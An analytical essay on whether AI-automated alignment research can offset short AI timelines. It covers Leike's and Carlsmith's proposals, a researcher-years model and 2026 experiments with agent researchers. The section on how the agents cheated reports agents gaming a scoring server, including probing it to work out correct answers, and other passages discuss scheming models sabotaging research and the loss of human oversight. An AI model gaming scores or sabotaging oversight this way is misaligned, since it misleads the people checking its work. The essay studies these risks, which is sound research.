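# Automated alignment research and the link between short AI timelines and preparedness

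## Why short timelines are taken to mean poor preparation

AI timelines are estimates of how many calendar years remain until someone builds AI systems powerful enough to be catastrophic if misaligned. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Short timelines are a few years and long ones are decades. Short timelines are no longer a fringe position. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its announcement of a new research team, that superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) could arrive within the decade.

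Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, for example by making models that write better code, reason for longer or cost less to run. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Some alignment researchers create small, harmless settings in which a model misbehaves, to see how easily misbehaviour arises and which remedies remove it. Others try to read a model's inner workings, or use a weaker but trusted model to monitor a stronger one. Alignment in this sense concerns a system's motives, not its skill or morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on automating alignment research, gives the example of an AI that is aligned with its user, a ruthless scammer, and runs a massive phishing campaign for him or her.

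### From fewer years to less preparation

People who fear misaligned AI usually take short timelines as a sign that the world will be badly prepared. They reason that making very powerful AI safe takes a certain amount of alignment research, which nobody has finished. A small number of human researchers do this work at a roughly steady rate, so the amount they finish before dangerous systems arrive depends on how much time they have. On this reasoning, if those systems arrive in 2030 instead of 2040, most of the research that might have made them safe will not be done.

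Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives the sharpest version of this argument in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He imagines AI labour massively speeding up capabilities research while alignment research still depends on "slow, scarce humans". He calls this a recipe for disaster unless alignment needs only a little labour or developers hold back on capabilities.

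Short timelines suggest poor preparation only if much of the work on alignment remains, and researchers disagree about how much labour the problem needs. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a survey of opinion in early 2026, describes a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, most of the preparation already exists and an early arrival date does little harm. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research,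 expects a good deal to break once they are. Experience with today's models cannot settle the disagreement, which is about models that do not exist yet.

The field's small size limits the rate of work. Transformer estimates that about 100 researchers worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about 600 by 2025. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, reports a 2026 count that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai made for the columnist. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or roughly one in thirty of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the figures were too low, but none of them supplied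 a better one. The 373 and the 600 are not directly comparable, because Glass.ai looked at only four companies and used a broad meaning of safety that includes, for instance, staff who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis.

The field grew sixfold in seven years, or about 29% a year, and this growth strengthens the inference from short timelines to poor preparation. If the field stayed at 600 people, it would do 3,000 person-years of research in five years and 6,000 in ten. If it keeps growing at 29% a year, the totals are about 6,100 and 28,000, so the longer timeline allows more than four times as much work rather than twice as much. The gap is wider because a short timeline loses the later years, when the field would have the most researchers.

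The wish to slow AI development rests at least partly on the same reasoning. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about*, reported that researchers told NPR in September 2026 that the leading companies were too busy racing towards more capable and autonomous systems while safety fell behind. Three days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, described chief executives of AI companies calling for a slowdown themselves. A slowdown adds calendar years, but how much preparation it adds depends on who is working during those years and what they are working on.

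### Calendar years, researcher-years and reliable results

Anyone who reads preparation off the calendar is treating three quantities as one: calendar years, researcher-years, and results that people can rely on.

Timelines are estimated in calendar years, and a pause adds calendar years. Research effort can be measured in researcher-years, each being the work one unaided human researcher does in a year. On Transformer's figures, a calendar year held about 100 researcher-years of work in 2018 and about 600 in 2025, so the work done per calendar year had grown about sixfold before any AI system did research. AI agents could increase it much further, because a company with enough chips can add copies of an agent far faster than anyone can train a new researcher.

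Calendar time may still matter. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a point by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that some necessary pieces of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if others are easy. If Soares is right, ten thousand researcher-years of work done in one calendar year would achieve less than the same amount spread over twenty years.

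Effort is also a poor guide to results. People are protected by training methods that still work on the next, more powerful system, or by tests that catch misalignment. A field can work for decades and produce few results that are useful in this way. Transformer gives the example of Alzheimer's research, where a high-profile 2006 paper helped cement the theory that a subtype of amyloid protein causes the disease. Researchers followed the theory for nearly twenty years, possibly in the wrong direction, although the paper contained clear evidence of fraud. A count of researcher-years over that period would have shown a great deal of preparation.

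In a footnote to its 2023 Superalignment announcement, OpenAI said that a solution to the alignment problem would have to come with a case strong enough to persuade other machine learning and safety researchers that it works. That standard is demanding, and haste makes it harder to meet. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog defends a trial-and-error approach built on about six separate safeguards, which the author calls bumpers. The author concedes that the approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that developers who keep reusing the same tests will start to select for models that get past them, but argues that nothing better is available if capabilities keep advancing as fast as anticipated. Short timelines could therefore reduce the chance of reliable results both by leaving fewer researcher-years and by lowering the standard for what counts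 as safe enough.

### How timelines enter the argument for catastrophe

An argument that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe by some date depends on several conditions all being true. Someone must build powerful enough systems by then, and the systems must be misaligned. Their developers must fail to notice, or notice and go ahead anyway. The rest of society must then fail to contain the damage. People with short timelines by definition think the first condition is more likely, but they tend to think the others are more likely too.

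In his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith names three "security factors": progress on safety itself, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when the risk is too high. Each takes time to build up. If powerful systems arrive in four years rather than twenty, researchers will have fewer methods for aligning them, evaluators will have watched fewer systems fail, and governments will have had less time to agree on limits and work out how to enforce them.

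Developers would also get fewer attempts at alignment. Garriga-Alonso is optimistic largely because he thinks they can fail many times, survive, and learn from each mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, still fears there is too little time for repeated attempts before AI reaches human level.

A forecaster who predicts an earlier date raises the probability of several conditions at once, so the probability that all of them hold rises by more than any single condition would suggest. Much of that rise depends on the assumption that preparation accumulates with calendar time. If AI systems could do a large part of the preparation themselves, an early date would still make the first condition more likely, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether the systems are misaligned or whether anyone would notice.

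### Where the contrary idea came from

Leike made the best-known early proposal of this kind in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* he suggested that humans could aim for a system just aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research, and use it to help align more capable systems. They would then not need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He borrowed the name from business, where a minimum viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that is useful to anyone.

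Leike argued that alignment researchers had more ideas than people to pursue them, and that automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress. He also thought that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one, so people might be able to pick the best of a million proposals from a future language model even if they could not have written it themselves. The main drawback, he acknowledged, was that experimental alignment research is much like other machine learning research day to day, so a system that can do alignment research may be close to one that speeds up other machine learning research even more. But he expected machine learning research to be automated anyway.

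A commenter on the post agreed that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was extremely important, but saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail" and considered doing the research by hand about as important. The commenter's best argument for doing it by hand was that working hard on alignment is a great way to learn how to automate it.

OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme on 5 July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. The team would need a training method that still worked on tasks too hard for humans to judge, ways of checking the resulting model, and a trial of the whole process on models it had deliberately misaligned. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical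 problems and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. It admitted that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent system, and was openly betting that AI labour could make up for the short time it had allowed.

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, cited half a dozen unnamed sources who said that the team had never received anything close to the 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes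 struggling for computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. The episode is weak evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher can work, because the team closed with more than three of its four years left. It published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but lack of computing power held back its more ambitious plans.

Leike brought the idea to Anthropic, and Carlsmith wrote its fullest defence in two essays in 2025. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI speeds up capabilities research, which produces still more capable AI. In the safety loop, safe access to capable AI improves the security factors, which makes it safe to use the next, more capable system. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

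Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP more strictly than Leike had, as AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one where humans do all the research and one where they first build an alignment MVP. He argues that building the MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP. They might be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence unaided. He also expects the MVP route to be faster, though he grants that this is disputable.

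Carlsmith sees three broad ways automated alignment research could fail. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. The AI systems may be scheming, that is, strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and may sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Or developers may not give the effort enough time, computing power and staff. He lists long timelines, which would leave room for much more human research, as one alternative to automation, but thinks it unwise to rely on them.

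The leaders of MIRI, as Carlsmith understands them, disagree with him. They think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until there has been radical progress on alignment, that only humans with enhanced abilities could make this progress, and that making it would probably require a long global pause. If they are right, the number of years left is a fair measure of preparation, and short timelines do mean poor preparation. If Carlsmith is right, preparation depends less on the number of years than on how many researcher-years of alignment work AI can add to each one before dangerous systems arrive, and on how much of that work people can rely on.

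## How AI research labour could replace calendar time

AI labour can replace calendar time only if the speed-up in capabilities research carries over to alignment research. People must also be able to build a trustworthy AI researcher before they know how to build a trustworthy superintelligence.

### Two loops that draw on the same labour

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the capabilities loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). AI systems take over research tasks, which enlarges the effective workforce, and that workforce then builds better AI systems. A company can put these to work almost immediately because better software needs no new factory. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at this kind of research, one leading company's chips could sustain the equivalent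 of at least a few million top human researchers, assuming running costs like today's.

How much faster research would go depends partly on diminishing returns, since each improvement tends to take more work to find than the last. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, r. After full automation, progress slows if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Both conditions are very uncertain, because the estimates rest on limited data, and a shortage of chips for experiments or training runs that last three months or more could slow progress.

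The speed-up so far is much smaller. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). METR thinks AI help likely contributed.

The safety loop needs the same kind of worker because, as Leike noted in 2022, experimental alignment research is much like other machine learning research day to day. In his January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic still wrote most of their research code by hand at the start of 2025, but that a year later Claude, the company's AI model, was writing almost all of it. Claude also did most of the transcript reading and probed other models for misbehaviour.

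One turn of the safety loop would begin, roughly, when developers become confident enough in one generation of AI to use it for research under supervision. Many copies would then try out training methods, look for ways to catch misbehaviour, and examine the next generation. If the work is good, developers can use the next generation safely too, and it does better research. If they can't make the next generation safe, they have to stop until they can, which is why Carlsmith also wants AI labour to strengthen people's ability to restrain development.

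The two loops might run at similar speeds. Chan and colleagues expect that in largely digital fields, such as cybersecurity, AI could speed up defences as much as threats. They contrast this with biology, where AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself while people must manufacture and deliver the vaccine. Alignment research looks more like cybersecurity, because its subjects are computer programs that researchers can copy, alter and rerun.

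Google DeepMind's safety approach, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), does not rely on any limit to how much AI improves in a calendar year. The company's researchers accept that rapid acceleration would leave people very little time to notice problems and react, and say that AI may therefore have to take on more of the safety work.

### Why an AI researcher should be easier to align

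The safety loop has to start with an automated researcher that people can trust, and building one is itself an alignment problem. The plan makes sense only if this problem is easier than the alignment problem as a whole.

Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. This is true almost by definition, because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP. Weaker systems would probably count too, and developers could choose whichever was easiest to build.

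Leike argues that a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, a human-level AI researcher, would be easier to align than a superintelligence because alignment researchers will be able to read and understand what it is doing. They can't count on being able to follow a superintelligence. His target is a model aligned enough for his team to trust it with alignment research more than they trust themselves.

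A short timeline might even help with this step. Carlsmith reasons that if human-level AI researchers arrive soon, developers will probably have built them much like today's models, and in 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming. That reassurance is now harder to rely on because, according to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations have recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

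A sceptic could accept that the MVP is no harder and still think that it contains nearly all the difficulty. If any AI that does serious science must make long-term plans and understand its own situation, and any AI like that will scheme, then people would face most of the danger at the first step. Carlsmith doubts this, because an individual AI could work on limited tasks with short-term targets even though the field may have a long-term goal. He also questions how much an AI that studies the inner workings of a model needs to know about the wider world. I think this disagreement is the main crux.

 

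Building AI to help with a task can waste time even when it is an easier first step, just as building a robot to fold one basket of laundry would. Carlsmith thinks AI help is worth building when the task is hard to do unaided, the AI would help a lot, and building the AI is much easier than doing the task. He finds it plausible that alignment meets these conditions, and points out that people already assume they will use AI help in capabilities research, where hardly anyone imagines humans building a superintelligence without it.

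Once an alignment MVP exists, the remaining work could go much faster, because a company can run many copies at once. If its chips could sustain a million expert-level researchers, 1% of them would be 10,000, or about seventeen times the 600 people Transformer counted in the field in 2025. The company would still have to assign them to alignment, and it's possible that no amount of expert-level research can solve the problem. Even then, Carlsmith thinks automated research could produce evidence of the danger, which would give people a reason to stop.

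### Doing the research and being in charge of it

An alignment MVP can work under human supervision. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good. Before that point, AI could do all the research while people read the results as they came in and stepped in only when they saw a problem. Experiments would not each have to wait for a person, though people could still check only a limited amount of the work.

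Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research of every kind into work, review and decisions. Companies have handed most of the work to AI. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Review is also moving to AI. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Humans still make most of the decisions, including setting the overall direction of research and making the most consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. But Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. None of these figures separates alignment research from other research.

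*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) contains the objection that fully automating alignment research is a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that takes over the research would be the last piece of alignment work that humans did. If they then withdrew, they could not correct that first system if it turned out to be misaligned. This is a good objection to complete hand-off, but a much weaker one to an alignment MVP whose work people still review and can stop.

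However, an alignment MVP may not stay supervised for long. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan that ends with humans handing over primary responsibility for research once agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task. Companies also have a reason to hand it over sooner, because keeping people involved slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the same sessions would finish in a fifth of the time.

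### A simple model of preparation

A simple model can illustrate how much alignment research AI would have to do to make up for lost years. The numbers used here are round and are not forecasts.

Suppose that H alignment researchers work until dangerous systems arrive, T calendar years from now. Without AI help, capabilities researchers would have needed K years to reach the same systems. With it, they make K years' worth of progress in T years, so AI speeds up their work by an average factor of K/T, the capability multiplier c.

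AI speeds up alignment research as well, by the alignment multiplier, m. The pass-through, β, is the share of the capabilities speed-up that alignment research also gets:

m = 1 + β(c − 1)

If β is 0, AI doesn't speed up alignment research. If β is 1, AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities research, and if β is above 1, it speeds up alignment research more.

Preparation, P, is the number of researchers times the number of years times the alignment multiplier. Replacing c with K/T gives:

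P = H × T × m = HT[1 + β(K/T − 1)] = H[(1 − β)T + βK]

Each researcher contributes a weighted average of calendar time and the distance to dangerous systems. The more alignment research shares in the speed-up, the more weight shifts from calendar time to distance. AI help can start small and grow without changing the result, as long as β stays constant.

If dangerous systems are 20 years away at the unaided pace and AI brings them forward to five years from now, c is 4. With a β of 0.5, m is 2.5, and a field of 600 researchers does 600 × 5 × 2.5 = 7,500 researcher-years of work. The table gives totals for other arrival dates and values of β.

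| Calendar years until dangerous systems (K = 20) | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 | 13,200 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 7,500 | 12,000 | 13,800 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 6,600 | 12,000 | 14,160 |

Each calendar year that acceleration removes reduces preparation by H(1 − β) researcher-years, which is 600 when β is 0 and 300 when β is 0.5. People who measure preparation by calendar time alone are assuming that β is 0. In that column, cutting the wait from 20 years to five removes three quarters of the preparation. When β is 1, the field does 12,000 researcher-years of work whether the systems take 20 years or two. When β is above 1, faster automation increases total preparation.

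The same model gives the amount of alignment research done during each step in capabilities. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider, a year's worth of capabilities progress takes about five weeks. In those five weeks, the field would do 60 researcher-years of alignment work if β were 0, 330 if it were 0.5 and 600 if it were 1. With a β of 0.5, the figure would stay above 300 however fast capabilities research became. Whether the safety loop keeps up with the capabilities loop therefore depends heavily on β.

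An informal poll at Anthropic offers a rough way to estimate β. Leike reports that in late 2025, alignment managers there were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If the smaller teams would get as much done with AI as the full teams without it, m was between about 1.1 and 1.3. If c was 2, based on the doubling in the pace of capabilities progress that METR reported, β was between about 0.1 and 0.3. This estimate is very shaky because the poll recorded managers' impressions at the start of the faster period, and because AI may have caused only part of the doubling, in which case c was lower and β higher.

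*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. This also points to a β below 1, at least for a while. The forecast is based on about a week of work, and its conclusions are meant to be taken lightly.

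### Short because research is fast, or short because the systems are near

A timeline can be short without any acceleration, if dangerous systems are only five years away at the unaided pace. Then K and T are both 5, c is 1, and alignment research has no speed-up to share in, so preparation is 600 × 5 = 3,000 researcher-years whatever the value of β.

Two forecasters could therefore agree on the date and disagree about how prepared the world will be. Suppose both expect dangerous systems in five years and put β at 0.5. The one who thinks AI will compress 20 years of progress into that time should expect 7,500 researcher-years of alignment work. The one who thinks the systems are close even without AI speeding up progress should expect 3,000. A third forecaster, who expects AI to compress ten years of progress into five, should expect 4,500.

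The distinction also matters when a forecaster learns something new. Suppose new evidence brings the date forward by one year for the forecaster who expects 20 years of progress in five years. If the evidence is that AI speeds up capabilities research fivefold rather than fourfold, expected preparation falls from 7,500 researcher-years to 7,200. If the evidence is instead that the systems are only 16 years of progress away, with the speed-up still fourfold, it falls to 6,000. Both updates move the date by the same amount, but the second reduces preparation by five times as much because it removes a year in which AI would have been helping with alignment.

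### What the model takes for granted

A number of researcher-years is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many the problem requires. The model assumes this requirement is fixed. If it were 10,000 researcher-years, and dangerous systems were 20 years of progress and five calendar years away, β would have to be at least 0.78 to meet it. In reality, the requirement may grow as AI becomes more capable. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

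The model also holds the number of human researchers at 600. If the field kept growing at 29% a year and AI multiplied everyone's work, calendar time would matter even when β was 1. Compressing 20 years of progress into five would yield about 24,000 researcher-years of alignment work, while compressing it into ten would yield about 55,000, because the field would have more time to grow. This growth matters less if AI systems come to do most of the research without humans.

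The speed of capabilities research also depends partly on alignment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research, so trouble with alignment may slow capabilities research down. That would give alignment researchers more time when they needed it, but it would help only with misalignment that developers noticed or that made their systems less useful.

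The model also treats all alignment work as interchangeable, so that a thousand AI agents working for a year can replace one person working for a thousand years. This assumption fails for serial work, whose steps must be done in order. Finally, the model counts every result as sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it. In that case, a larger P would make developers more willing to go ahead without making it any safer. The following sections examine what determines β and whether the results would be sound.

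## What AI agents have achieved on alignment problems so far

Nobody has measured β directly. The nearest evidence comes from a few experiments in 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents a research problem, some computing power and a few days to work on it. Anthropic ran two of them with "automated alignment researchers", its term for AI agents that propose, run and interpret alignment experiments with little human direction. Its agents beat human researchers on problems that a computer can score. A Princeton-led group gave agents open-ended research questions, and experts rejected the agents' papers.

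### Weak teachers and strong students

People who train an AI smarter than themselves will sometimes give it wrong feedback without realising. Researchers can't yet test what happens then, so they use a stand-in called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model takes the human's role. It labels training examples, some of them incorrectly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The stronger model's performance can range from no better than the weak model's to as good as if every label had been correct. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on the same problem.

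Researchers score a training method by its performance gap recovered (PGR), which is how far it gets from the worst case to the best:

PGR = (student's score with the weak teacher − teacher's own score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's own score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time after learning from correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

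Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, its study of agents working on this problem, in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The researchers chose small models partly to keep each training run under two hours. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

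Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that returned a PGR for any set of answers the agent submitted. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the workspaces. They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for reading a model's inner workings, but otherwise let the agents decide what to try.

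Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the final test into a practice test, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that test.

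Testing the agents' methods on tasks they were not developed for is a better check. The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to judging maths answers and computer code, changing only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Much of the gain was therefore real, though not all of it carried over to the new tasks.

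One of the agents' ideas carried over less well to a commercial model when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method assumes that the weak teacher makes predictable errors. It compares the teacher's labels with the strong model's own judgement before training, estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong, and trains the strong model on corrected labels. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points on examples kept out of training, which was within the noise.

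Anthropic's plain-language account calls the method tried at production scale the agents' most effective, but the paper reports that it scored 0.78 on the small models, well below the top score of 0.97. Nobody has reported trying the top-scoring method at production scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the trial failed because they made Sonnet 4 give its own judgements as A or B without reasoning first, which was too crude. They also acknowledge that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they develop their ideas on, which could also explain the failure. A single failed trial can't distinguish between the two explanations.

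### How the agents cheated

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher and choose that answer. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to be judging to see which ones worked. Some tried many random starting points for training, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.

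In the most inventive trick, an agent used the scoring server to work out the correct answers. For each of the five questions it was least sure of, it changed only that answer, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score went up.

None of the researchers had predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries, so they don't undermine the 0.97. But people had to spend time supervising the agents even on a problem with a clear numerical score, and the $22 an hour does not include that time.

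### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem, but Anthropic's second study dealt with faults that models have now. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. In August, the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), extended the approach to ten failures and compared the agents with a larger group of people. The reissued paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

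For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that showed it clearly and three to five benchmarks that measured it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score an agent's method closed. They combined these shares so that the method got zero for that failure if any benchmark score failed to improve.

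| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal, ignoring what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately represents as false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
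| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

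In each run, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, picked a method, and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the target model, and a separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to build on.

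The rules were stricter than in April. Agents never saw the test questions, and they could not train the target model to imitate a stronger one, which would have been an easy way to pass on Claude's good behaviour. The agents mostly improved on known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that builds on published work.

### Did the improvements last outside the benchmarks?

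For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, although the largest of these models had only about 14 billion parameters.

A harder test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation and a judge model scores the worst thing the target does, from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, but by widely varying amounts. In three-turn conversations, the best method against prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. The best method against deception, which had closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks, lowered it only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over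 a quarter of the way to the safest possible score.

The method ranked in the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the Petri audit as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle-ranked method achieved almost all of the winner's improvement. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't say whether further work on the benchmarks stops helping. If it does, the later hours of the agents' search would have raised benchmark scores without making the models much safer.

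Agents working on only one benchmark produced methods that hardly generalised. One team closed 71% of the gap on a prompt-injection benchmark, but its method closed only 2% on a second and made the model worse on a third. Success on all ten failures therefore depended on people having built several good benchmarks for each failure and checked samples of the questions and answers by hand.

Safety training can also make a model less useful. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their tests were too small to detect anything except a large drop. The methods for all ten failures passed, although instruction-following got worse with each one, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them.

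In separate week-long runs, twelve agents at a time worked on reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. They reduced all ten, and the average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger. The agents also found methods that scored much better, but these made the models refuse harmless requests, which the researchers had prohibited in advance. Of the 73 methods rejected for the smaller model, 69 broke this rule.

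The revised paper reflects some of these limits. Its abstract now describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, whereas the first version left out "largely". It calls the human proposals "one-shot", and it no longer describes the benchmarks as objective judges in contrast to fallible humans. The main results did not change. "Well-characterized" in the new title restricts the claim to failures that people already know how to recognise and measure.

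### The contest with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 proposals from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per proposal and could use AI to find papers and help with the writing, but the central idea had to be their own. The team then carried out each proposal and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The proposals covered seven of the ten failures.

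The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. That average includes three where no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

The people could not revise their proposals, so a person whose proposal damaged the model's arithmetic scored zero, while an agent whose first attempt did the same could see the result and try again. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring raised it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They also point out that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas.

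The agents' lead over humans on deception is much smaller when the best methods are compared instead of the averages. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both methods centered on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. On this failure at least, the agents' main advantage over the best human researcher seems to have been the chance to refine the idea.

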